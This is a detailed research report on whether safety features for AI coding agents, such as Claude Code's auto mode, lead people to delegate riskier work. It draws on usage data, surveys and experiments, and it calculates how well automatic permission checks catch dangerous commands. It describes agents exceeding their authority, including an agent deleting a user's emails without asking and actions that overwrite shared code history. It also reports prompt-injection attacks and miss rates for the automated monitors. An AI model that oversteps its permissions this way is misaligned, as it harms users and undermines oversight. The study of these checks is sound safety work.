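Anthropic uses the scores to compare actions, not as precise measurements. It also could not tell whether actions were real. Some of the cryptocurrency trades may have been simulations, and many of the riskiest actions, such as hiding code that steals passwords for other services, were probably security tests.

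Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. However, a small share of calls can correspond to a large share of jobs. If every job takes 100 calls and only the last one, an email to a customer, is irreversible, then 1% of calls are irreversible but every job includes one. The sample also gives more weight to work with many small steps, such as editing code.

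Some human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as changing one line of code, and in 67% of calls on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The lower rate on complex tasks doesn't show that operators supervise dangerous tasks less, because complex tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous. For example, a short command that deletes a shop's orders does more harm than a half-finished compiler. Anthropic suggests that human involvement may be lower on complex tasks because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and because a disproportionate share of these tasks may come from experienced users.

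### Approved prompts and rejected plans

When Anthropic announced the new default in August, it reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it had reported in March. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

The contrast is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations. If 97% of commands are harmless, someone who reads every prompt carefully will also approve 97% of them. People may also reject a plan only to improve it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the menu option is "No, keep planning", after which the operator can describe what to change. The developer might send back a migration plan because it splits the address field in the wrong place. In an Anthropic experiment, most of the 1,053 paid testers approved a clearly dangerous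 command, which is stronger evidence that people approve by reflex.

Many users have also set their agents to ask permission less often. As of June, 49.5% of active users in the terminal had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python. Allowing Python is nearly as permissive as allowing any command, because the agent can write and run a Python program that connects to the live database.

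A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The share of users who prefer it could be different, because heavy users are counted once for every session. If a tenth of users run half of all sessions and start half of theirs in bypass mode, they account for the whole 25%. Some of these sessions presumably took place in sandboxes, as Anthropic recommends. To judge how much exposure they involved, we would need to know what the agent could access.

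### Has the work become riskier?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to sort about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by their main purpose. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. Operating software includes deploying it, configuring it and monitoring running systems. The study also estimated what each job would have cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%.

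Deploying software can usually do more damage than repairing it on a developer's own machine, so operators were probably exposed to more risk. The price of a job is weaker evidence of its risk, because an elaborate slide deck may cost more than a one-line change to the payment system.

Auto mode can't explain most of this shift, because it arrived in the last weeks of the period and at first only for the Team plan. Other protections might have contributed, or people might have trusted newer models more. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, too few to show whether the same people handed over riskier jobs or new people arrived with different ones.

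### What practitioners say about granting permission

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they decide what an agent may do. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of those 107, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% when the access had clear bounds. Smaller majorities were more willing when they trusted the tool or its vendor (57.0%) or when safeguards constrained risky actions (55.1%).

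The first answer doesn't necessarily involve more risk. A developer who lets the agent delete anything in a disposable copy of the database risks little, because the sandbox contains the damage. The answer about safeguards is closer to risk compensation, but giving an agent more permissions doesn't necessarily mean giving it riskier tasks. A developer might approve more commands during the same test migration and still do the live one by hand. The survey also didn't measure how much more people would allow, so we can't tell from it how much of a safeguard's benefit they would give up.

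In the interviews, some practitioners described approval fatigue. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that they "stopped caring". In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. Other interviewees described deadline pressure, including one who said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would not read anything and would just test the result.

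About 77% of practitioners also said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights. If people keep to these limits, a better check will not affect the most dangerous work. But people often describe themselves as more careful than they are, and they may find these limits hard to keep when a customer is waiting.

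### Serious work in ordinary chats

People already use chatbots for serious work, and they can read the answers before acting on them. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's chat website from 25 April to 9 May 2026. A model rated each task by how hard it would be to undo, who would see the result and how much harm an error could do.

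Among Claude conversations that involved a task, 44% were "consequential", meaning that they affected outsiders, were difficult to undo or had a large impact inside an organisation. Another 12% were "high stakes", such as a contract with legal liability, bringing the total to 56%. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its summary that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, but 34% of conversations had no task to rate, so the share of all conversations is about 37%.

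People engaged more when more was at stake. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns in the lowest-stakes tier and 12.4 in the highest, and the share in which people used the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. This is a good sign, but the study excludes Claude Code and Anthropic's other agents. An agent may act before anybody has read its work, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a contract still has to sign it.

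The Stanford data also cover only two weeks, so they can't show whether people were bringing riskier work than before. Shao and colleagues tested each rating instruction on just ten conversations, rewriting it until the model's answers matched their own on all ten. The model could still have misjudged many of the others.

### From a test inbox to a real one

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. Fortune (2026) reports that she had first tried it on a small "toy" inbox, with instructions to check with her before acting. On her real inbox, it started deleting emails without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. According to a message the agent sent afterwards, which appears in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had deleted or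 archived hundreds of emails.

The size of the real inbox was probably the cause. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw compresses earlier text in a long session, and an instruction can get lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue thought her main inbox might have been too large for the agent. She had already deleted every instruction she could find that told it to be proactive. But her request to check first was only text in the agent's memory, so it could not block a deletion the way a database's access roles block a query.

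Yue gave her explanation in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*: "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks."

This operator clearly raised the stakes. Her words suggest misplaced trust in the agent more than risk compensation, since weeks of success had reassured her. The toy inbox was too small to reveal the problem, much like the developer's ten clean test migrations. But the instruction to check first may also have made her feel safe. If she wouldn't have let the agent into her real inbox without that instruction, then risk compensation played a part, and the instruction protected her much less than she thought.

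### Five explanations

Risk compensation competes with at least four other explanations for what operators do, and each predicts something different about the tasks they hand over.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Risk compensation | An operator hands over higher-stakes tasks after gaining a protection, and lower-stakes ones after losing it |
| Approval fatigue | The stakes stay the same, but the operator reads prompts less carefully as they pile up |
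| Automation complacency | The stakes stay the same, but the operator watches less the longer nothing goes wrong |
| Justified trust in better models | The stakes rise as the agent becomes more reliable, even if its protections don't change |
| A changing mix of users | The average stakes change, but individual operators keep handing over the same kinds of task |

Approval fatigue has the most direct support, because practitioners describe it themselves and most testers in Anthropic's experiment missed a dangerous command. But it doesn't explain why anyone would give the agent a more dangerous job.

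Experienced users interrupted the agent more, which counts against a simple version of the explanation that they had become complacent. But they had also given up many of the approval prompts, so their overall supervision may have decreased. They may also have had harder tasks, which need more interruptions anyway.

The evidence on justified trust is mixed. The longest turns lengthened smoothly rather than jumping with each model release, which suggests that better models were not the only reason for greater autonomy, although people might need weeks to discover what a new model can do. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This fits justified trust, but these users know the product unusually well. Neither result measures the stakes of the tasks.

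The mix of users changed as Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic thinks this may be partly because of the new users and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Such shifts can make a trend in the average misleading in either direction.

None of these data can test for risk compensation, in which operators give agents riskier tasks when protections increase. Testing for it would require comparing the stakes of the same operator's tasks before and after a protection changed. Comparing the risk of API calls with and without safeguards would not be enough, because companies presumably put the most safeguards on their most dangerous agents. Calls with safeguards could therefore be riskier even if the safeguards had no effect on which tasks operators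 assigned.

The explanations can also combine. The shop's developer might switch to bypass mode out of fatigue with the prompts, then trust the agent with the live database after a month without accidents.

### The change of default as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, researchers compare groups that happened to receive something at different times, as Cohen and Einav did with seat belt laws. Anthropic created such a difference on 14 August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for individual and Team subscribers. It left the mode optional for Enterprise customers, API users and people using Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms.

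Version 2.1.283 of Claude Code later extended the default to every plan. It was already out on 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the change. The later group can therefore serve as a comparison for about six weeks at most, or somewhat longer for companies that were slow to update.

Suppose that, over those weeks, the share of sessions in which people ask the agent to work on live data rises from 4% to 6% in the early group and from 5% to 6% in the later group. The later group's rise of one percentage point estimates what would have happened without the new default, so the default added about one point. If the default moved only 40% of the early group's sessions into auto mode, one point overall implies a rise of about 2.5 points in those sessions. The later group's share should also rise when its default changes. If it doesn't, something else probably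 caused the early group's extra rise.

The researchers would have to measure what operators asked for rather than count the agent's dangerous actions, because the automatic check changes which actions go ahead even when the requests are the same. Raters who don't know the permission mode could rate the stakes of each opening request and the systems the agent could reach. They should rate the size of the job separately, because operators who want convenience should hand over longer jobs, whereas risk compensation would lead them to hand over more dangerous ones. Following the same accounts throughout would keep changes in the mix of users from affecting the results.

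Outside researchers could conceivably do this. Anthropic has already let three groups, including the Stanford team, design studies of its usage data and see the combined results without reading any conversations. Weekly averages for each plan, limited to accounts active before August, would be enough for the basic comparison.

The comparison between the two groups could still mislead. Auto mode had been available to all users since 10 July, so many people in the later group may already have been using it, which would make the default's effect look smaller. The groups' work could also have changed in different ways for reasons unrelated to the default. A large company's developers may have a release schedule and an administrator, for example, while an individual subscriber may be a student who returns to university in September.

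Ishikawa (2026) reports in *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* that a July release opened auto mode on the cloud platforms and also made Claude Opus 4.8 the default model on two of them. If users in the later group were still learning what the new model could do in August, their tasks might have become more ambitious for that reason, and the comparison would understate the default's effect.

Six weeks may also be too short. Like the drivers with automatic steering, operators might change their behaviour only gradually.

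The hardest problem is separating the effects of safety from those of convenience, because auto mode both adds the check and removes most of the prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions.

People who had made bypass mode their default would be a cleaner test. They already saw almost no prompts, so moving to auto mode gives them more protection without much more convenience. If they started handing over riskier tasks, risk compensation would be a much more likely reason. On the early plans, Claude Code offered these people the switch once. Researchers should compare everyone on the early plans who had a bypass default, whether or not they accepted, with everyone on the later plans who had one. Comparing those who accepted with those who declined would be a mistake, because those who accepted may already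 have been planning riskier work.

Even then, the result would be about the automatic check, not the safety dial, because most operators in both groups could change their permission mode throughout. To test the dial, researchers would need a case where only the ability to adjust it changed, such as a company that kept its developers in auto mode but stopped letting them switch out of it.

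## Do experiments show that protection changes what people hand to an AI?

Usage data can't easily separate risk compensation from convenience or growing trust. An experiment could, if researchers gave a random half of the participants an extra protection and recorded how dangerous everyone's tasks were. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

Abouzahra (2026), in *The Mirage of Safety*, comes closest to planning an experiment on whether protection changes what people hand to an AI. Abouzahra suggests that when an AI agent interprets a message for someone, the person treats its verdict as a sign of safety, and so checks less and feels less threatened. The planned experiments cover sorting messages, sharing sensitive data and using AI tools without an employer's approval, but there are no results yet.

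*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) contains a simple template for a test in which decision-makers say how likely they are to go ahead with a risky choice. A second version adds that a new regulation has reduced the risk. The decision-makers were language models, so the results don't show what people would do.

All the other evidence is indirect.

### Do people hold back dangerous tasks?

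A protection can lead people to give an AI riskier work only if they were withholding that work before. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied this reluctance in 20 computer science students. Each student did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

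| Task | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which version of an assignment to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said the riskiest aspect of the email task was that the agent didn't ask for confirmation before sending, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have paused first.

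Pochampally and colleagues designed the assignment check to have the highest stakes of any task, yet students wanted the fewest prompts there. The researchers suggest that people react to actions they can't undo and that others will see, rather than to high stakes alone. They acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways at once, and call for an experiment that varies these separately. One important difference is that in the assignment check the agent only named a file, which the student would still have had to submit. Similarly, the shop's developer may be relaxed about an agent that writes a migration plan but not about one that runs it.

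At the end, the students tended to agree that they would be comfortable using the agent only in a sandbox or another low-risk setting (4.00 out of 5), and agreed more strongly that they would use it in future with the right safeguards (4.45). Nine of the 20 would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks. This suggests that the students hold back some tasks out of fear and would hand them over if safeguards were in place.

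But students can easily say they would use an agent with "the right safeguards", and none of them received a safer one. The researchers also chose the tasks, invented the documents and supplied a test email account, so no student had to decide whether to hand over anything of their own.

Researchers found less sign of caution when they measured behaviour instead of attitudes. For *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) built a system for managing a website's posts and users, and had 73 undergraduates each do 16 tasks in it. Fifty of them could click through a task themselves or ask an AI agent to do it, and the researchers told half of these 50 to rely on the agent as much as possible. If people keep dangerous work for themselves, they should have used the agent less for updating and deleting records than for reading and creating them.

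The students showed no clear pattern of this kind. They sent the agent an average of 0.39 messages per task for reading, 0.39 for deleting, 0.35 for creating and 0.25 for updating, and these differences were not statistically significant. Dizon and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the number of messages is a crude measure. A student might send two messages about a deletion out of caution. Deleting a post also carried little risk for the students, since the system was built for an experiment. Still, the researchers recommend building confirmations and previews into the agent's actions instead of relying on people to hold back.

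Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the agent, much more than the type of task did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, also found that the autonomy they gave agents varied more between developers than between activities. In the survey, 12% supervised the agent closely even for testing, and 13% let it work independently even for planning. In a small experiment, a difference between two groups could therefore reflect who happened to be in each group. It would help to record what each person delegates before the protection is added.

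### Do people hand over more when an AI seems safer?

If people give an agent more when it seems safer, they should give it less when it seems less safe. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which of their data it could share. For each item, they could allow or refuse sharing, either permanently or just once. In five of the 20 questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

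People gave fewer standing permissions when the assistant asked for unnecessary data. In that case, 25.6% never chose "always share", compared with 17.2% when it asked only for necessary data. Part of this gap may be because fewer questions asked for unnecessary data, so people had fewer chances to choose "always share". But having fewer chances can't explain why more people also chose "never share" at least once (about 79%, compared with 68% when the assistant asked only for necessary data).

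This doesn't show that the mistakes made people more cautious in general, since they may have refused only the items the assistant didn't need. To test for a general effect, the researchers would have to compare how people answered requests for necessary data before and after seeing a mistake. Many people also missed the mistakes. When they wrongly believed the assistant needed an item, they shared it about 78% of the time, despite a warning on every question.

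Wu and colleagues found that people were less willing to share data when they had more to lose. They chose "always share" in 56% of decisions about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. People may therefore be withholding plenty of financial data that they would share if they felt better protected.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people who believed more strongly that an AI would be correct were more likely to hand it a decision. As the price model would predict, the link was weakest for questions about images, where people already delegated a lot. But the researchers measured people's beliefs instead of assigning them, and an accurate AI is different from a protected one. People who delegate more to a more accurate agent may just be trusting it for good reason.

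*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that came closest to varying a protection at random. The researchers asked 450 people for personal information, including some that the participants didn't want others to know. An agent then spoke for each person in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. One version of the agent asked for approval before every message, another never asked, and a third asked only when a second AI model detected sensitive information. The researchers also varied how much of the information the agent could see.

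People with the selective check trusted the agent more and worried less about their privacy than people who approved every message. They also felt more in control, although they had less control. Some of this confidence was misplaced, because the second model missed about 16% of the messages that revealed something sensitive. Of the people with the selective check, 68% noticed that the agent had leaked information, compared with 62% of those who approved every message. With about 150 people in each group, chance could easily produce this gap.

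It is much less clear whether feeling safer would lead people to hand over anything riskier. The selective check had no significant overall effect on people's willingness to use the agent. People also provided their secrets before they learned which version they would get, so the check could not affect how much they revealed. Describing the check first, then measuring whether people entrusted the agent with more sensitive information, would have tested this directly.

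### A dial from accuracy to profit

A dial can change what people ask of a machine even when it gives them no protection. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine do it and gave it instructions in one of three ways:

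| How people reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Writing a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Choosing example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who delegated were almost the same. Changing the labels on the dial made little difference.

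Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's moral discomfort with cheating. Someone who writes a rule has to state the lie explicitly, for instance by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a two. Someone who turns the dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how to get it, and may feel less responsible for the result. The researchers also asked people about their moral emotions, but the answers didn't clearly support any interpretation.

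This is different from risk compensation, because the dial gave people some moral distance from the lie but no protection. Cheating carried no penalty in the experiment, and none of the ways of instructing the machine made a bad outcome less likely or less severe.

Still, the result suggests that a safety dial with vague settings could increase risk by itself. The shop's developer might be unwilling to type "migrate the live orders without a backup", but might turn a slider towards "fast" and let the agent skip the backup. If the slider arrived together with a new automatic check, people could easily blame the check, mistakenly, for the riskier migration.

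About half of the participants delegated whichever method Köbis and colleagues offered, though the researchers had expected more to do so with the dial or the training examples. The method did change what people asked for, so a company that only counted the jobs its developers gave to agents would miss a similar effect.

In later experiments, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for at least some cheating in the die task. When the instructions asked for full cheating, language models complied about 95% of the time in the die task and 60% in a similar task about paying tax. Human agents complied about 25% to 40% of the time. Warnings to the models usually reduced the cheating, and an explicit ban attached to the user's instructions worked best.

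The researchers tested these warnings on instructions that people had already written, so we don't know how people would have responded to learning that the machine had a guardrail. They might have thought it pointless to ask for cheating, or they might have felt free to ask for more profit because they expected the guardrail to stop anything too dishonest, which would be close to risk compensation.

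### Does being able to adjust an AI matter by itself?

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied a simpler kind of control. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Before starting, most had to choose between using their own predictions and using those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned more if the predictions they used were accurate.

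Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its predictions. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule half of the predictions, 73% did.

A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. When people could not adjust the model's predictions, 47% chose to use it. The share was 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. The 2-percentile limit was almost as effective as the 10-percentile limit even though it offered very little protection. It could at best reduce the average error from 17.5 to 15.5, and only if the person moved every prediction in the right direction. People apparently wanted some control over the result, but the amount mattered little to them.

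In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model also thought more highly of its performance than people who could not. If a safety dial has the same effect, the developer could overestimate how safe the agent is. In the earlier model, the developer hands over six jobs when each causes four hours of harm. If having a dial makes the harm seem like three hours per job, the developer hands over a seventh. The dial has then added four hours of harm without preventing any.

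The additional delegation in these experiments was useful, however, because the model usually predicted better than people did. Those who could adjust it made smaller errors and earned more. Dietvorst and colleagues show that a little control makes people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm. But participants could not choose to give the model more important predictions, so the experiments don't show whether control also makes people use an algorithm for riskier tasks.

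It may also matter whether people can correct each result or only choose a setting beforehand. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021) tested both with 157 students who predicted share prices. Among students with no influence over the algorithm, 44% chose to use it, compared with 69% of those who could adjust each of its predictions by up to €5. This replicates the earlier result. In a third group, students could not change the predictions but could set how much weight the algorithm gave to market sentiment, and 58% chose to use it.

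Choosing a weight beforehand is closer to choosing a permission mode, while adjusting a prediction is more like editing an agent's plan. Each group had only about 50 students, so the rise from 44% to 58% could be due to chance. Students who adjusted predictions also had more opportunities to exercise control, because they could adjust ten predictions but choose the weight only once. An operator can usually change an agent's permission mode at any time, so the effect of a safety dial may lie between the effects of these two kinds of control.

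Adjustability alone therefore probably increases delegation when people can correct the results. The evidence is weaker for settings that people choose beforehand, and neither experiment tested whether people would hand over higher-stakes tasks.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would give several hundred professional developers the same simulated shop and the same agent. In each of five rounds, every developer would receive 12 database jobs and decide, before any work started, which to give the agent and which to do themselves. The agent would ask for permission equally often in every group, so that convenience could not explain a difference between groups.

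The developers would need to have real money at stake. Each job they handed over could earn them 60 cents for the time saved, but the agent would botch one job in ten. A botched job would cost the developer 50 cents, $2, $5 or $10 from a starting balance, depending on the job's grade. Every round would include three jobs of each grade.

Nobody would have extra protection in the first round, which would measure how much each person normally delegates. The researchers would then randomly assign the developers to four groups:

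| Group | Automatic check | Agent's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | Fixed |
| Silent check | Prevents half of the botched jobs, but developers don't know about it | Fixed |
| Announced check | The same check, and developers know what it does | Fixed |
| Dial | None | Developers can switch between two settings that earlier tests found equally safe |

The two groups with a check would differ only in what the developers knew, like the French holidaymakers who received the same sunscreen with different labels. If the silent group started handing the AI more than the control group did, the run of clean results would be the likely cause, because those developers would have no reason to feel protected. A difference between the dial group and the control group would show the effect of adjustability alone.

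These payments would give risk compensation a good chance to appear. Handing over a $10 job earns 60 cents, but its expected cost is $1 without the check and 50 cents with it. A developer who only wanted to earn as much as possible would therefore keep back the $10 jobs until learning about the check, then hand them all over. As a result, the check would raise the expected damage from $2.25 to about $2.63 a round.

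The main outcome would be each developer's exposure, which the researchers could calculate by adding up the damage each job the developer handed over would do if it went wrong. Because the check prevents half of the damage, the percentage rise in exposure equals the offset, the share of the check's expected benefit that is lost. For example, if knowing about the check raises developers' exposure by 10%, they lose 10% of that benefit.

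Each round should also include a few customer emails that the developers know the check doesn't cover. Under the price model, announcing the check would affect only the database jobs. If the developers also handed over more emails, the check would have made them bolder in general, as Gamble and Walker suggested bicycle helmets do.

The experiment would have to be fairly large because people differ so much. If the standard deviation of exposure were half its average, the experiment would need about 400 developers per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10% rise when there was no effect. Adjusting for each person's first-round choices could reduce this to about 140 per group, if those choices had a correlation of 0.8 with later ones.

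If exposure rose more in the announced group than in the silent group, that would be good evidence of risk compensation. The size of the rise might differ in ordinary work, though, because the researchers would have set the payments to encourage it, and losing $10 is very different from losing a shop's orders.

The strongest evidence against risk compensation would be similar exposure in those two groups, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes a rise of more than 10%. The developers would also have to remember the check and believe it worked. The lack of a statistically significant difference would not be enough on its own, because a small experiment could easily miss a large offset.

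## Could riskier tasks cancel the benefit of an automatic safety check?

We can use tests of how many dangerous actions an automatic check lets through to calculate how much more dangerous work operators would have to give AI agents to cancel the check's benefit.

### How the check decides

In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a second model judges each action it reviews in up to two stages. It first gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, with an instruction to err towards blocking. If the answer is yes, the model gets the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

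The second stage is meant to prevent needless blocks. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked only 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer or check lets through. On 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%.

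The second model receives the operator's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the check's decision. However, the check has little information about what a command will affect. If the agent picks a database called "orders_2", the command may not show whether it is the test copy. Anthropic has since given the check some of this context, such as whether a code repository is public.

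In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, "Clean up the PR" does not clearly authorise an agent to overwrite the code's shared history. Similarly, the shop's developer might write "tidy up the addresses" and lose the old address column.

The check mainly stops an agent from exceeding its instructions, so it could give little protection on the riskier jobs that risk compensation would lead a developer to authorise. If the developer names the live orders database and asks for the migration, the check may let it run, and a bug in the migration would presumably go through too.

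OpenAI's check for Codex rarely interrupts the user. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions would have left the sandbox and so needed review. The reviewing agent denied seven, and three of those ended with a question to the user. The agent missed about 10% of invented cases of overeager behaviour. OpenAI warns against treating the check as a guarantee of security.

### People and the check on the same commands

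Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

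The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Adding a reviewer who performed like the testers behind auto mode would raise the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check stopped about the same share throughout. This looks like approval fatigue, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

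The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own shop could stop taking orders after a bad command might read more carefully. The testers also didn't choose their tasks, so the study measures how well people review commands, but not which tasks they would give an agent if they had a better check. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

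### How far exposure would have to rise

An agent's dangerous actions would do some amount of damage, D, in a month if nobody stopped them. D rises when the operator gives the agent more jobs or jobs with higher stakes. If a reviewer misses a share m of the danger, the expected harm is m × D. Replacing people who miss 86.4% of the danger with a check that misses 11% therefore leaves the expected harm unchanged if D rises by a factor of 86.4/11, or about 7.9. In the earlier model of the developer's choices, this is where the offset reaches 100%.

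The table repeats the calculation for other reviewers and for the 17% miss rate. The careful reviewer is hypothetical.

| Who reviewed the actions before | Their miss rate | Break-even if the check misses 11% | Break-even if the check misses 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (bypass mode) | 100% | 9.1 times | 5.9 times |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 8.6 times | 5.6 times |
| Testers on average | 86.4% | 7.9 times | 5.1 times |
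| A careful reviewer | 10% | 0.9 times | 0.6 times |

In the bottom row, the check lets through more danger than the person did, so riskier tasks have no benefit to cancel. Anthropic acknowledges this in its March article, which calls the check "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

A few riskier jobs could raise D sevenfold or eightfold, though such a rise would be unlikely if operators could add only more of the same jobs. Suppose the developer gives the agent 20 test migrations a month, and a mistake on the live database does 100 times as much damage as one on the test database. Adding one live migration raises D from 20 units to 120, or six times as much, and adding two raises it to 220, or 11 times as much. If the check misses 11%, the shop is still safer with one live migration than it was with an inattentive reviewer, but less safe with two. If the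 check misses 17%, one live migration is enough to cancel the gain.

Smaller increases in D cancel part of the check's benefit. If D doubles, the shop loses about 15% of that benefit at the lower miss rate and about a quarter at the higher one.

The 86.4% and 11% miss rates describe the same planted commands, but the 17% comes from real cases that the testers never saw. People might miss more of the real cases, because an agent that oversteps while trying to help can look as if it is doing sensible work. They might also miss fewer, because they know their own projects. The factor of 5.1 assumes that they would miss the same share of real cases as of planted commands.

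The 17% is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the break-even point could be between about three and nine times. The true rate could be worse, because Anthropic used the same cases to tune the first stage and they include only actions that somebody noticed. It could also be better by now, because the check's usual model is newer than the one Anthropic tested in March.

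The miss rate was lower on artificial attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

Anthropic commissioned another test from a company called Trajectory Labs, which ran the same agents with and without a check. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the agent reads. In Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with the automatic reviewer, so agents would have to face about 3.3 times as many attacks to cancel the reviewer's benefit. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. Against the Claude models, no attack succeeded in auto mode and only 0.09% did in bypass mode, so nearly all of their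 protection in this test came from the models themselves rather than the check.

### When the request is ambiguous

An independent test found a far higher miss rate. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests in auto mode. The user's aim was clear each time, but many requests left open exactly what the agent should change. One asked it to cancel "my stale job" on a system that also held similar jobs the agent had to leave alone. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions the agent attempted beyond the user's authority, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

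Compared with testers who miss 86.4%, the break-even factor is now only about 1.07, so a rise in exposure of about 7% would cancel the whole gain. At the upper end of the confidence interval, there is no gain. Even an operator who moved from bypass mode, where nobody stops anything, would lose the benefit once exposure rose by 23%.

However, no tester reviewed these requests. Developers might catch most of the mistakes if they know which jobs are their own, or none if they are in a hurry. Ji and colleagues also caution against comparing their result with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. They tested one agent model in simulated environments, before Anthropic changed the check.

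The check's 81% miss rate on ambiguous requests matters more for operators who make such requests often. If ambiguous requests account for a tenth of the danger and the check misses 11% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 18% and the break-even factor is 4.8. If they account for half, the miss rate is 46% and the factor falls to 1.9. A developer who writes vaguer instructions can therefore lose much of the check's protection, even without assigning riskier tasks.

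### Harm in real sessions

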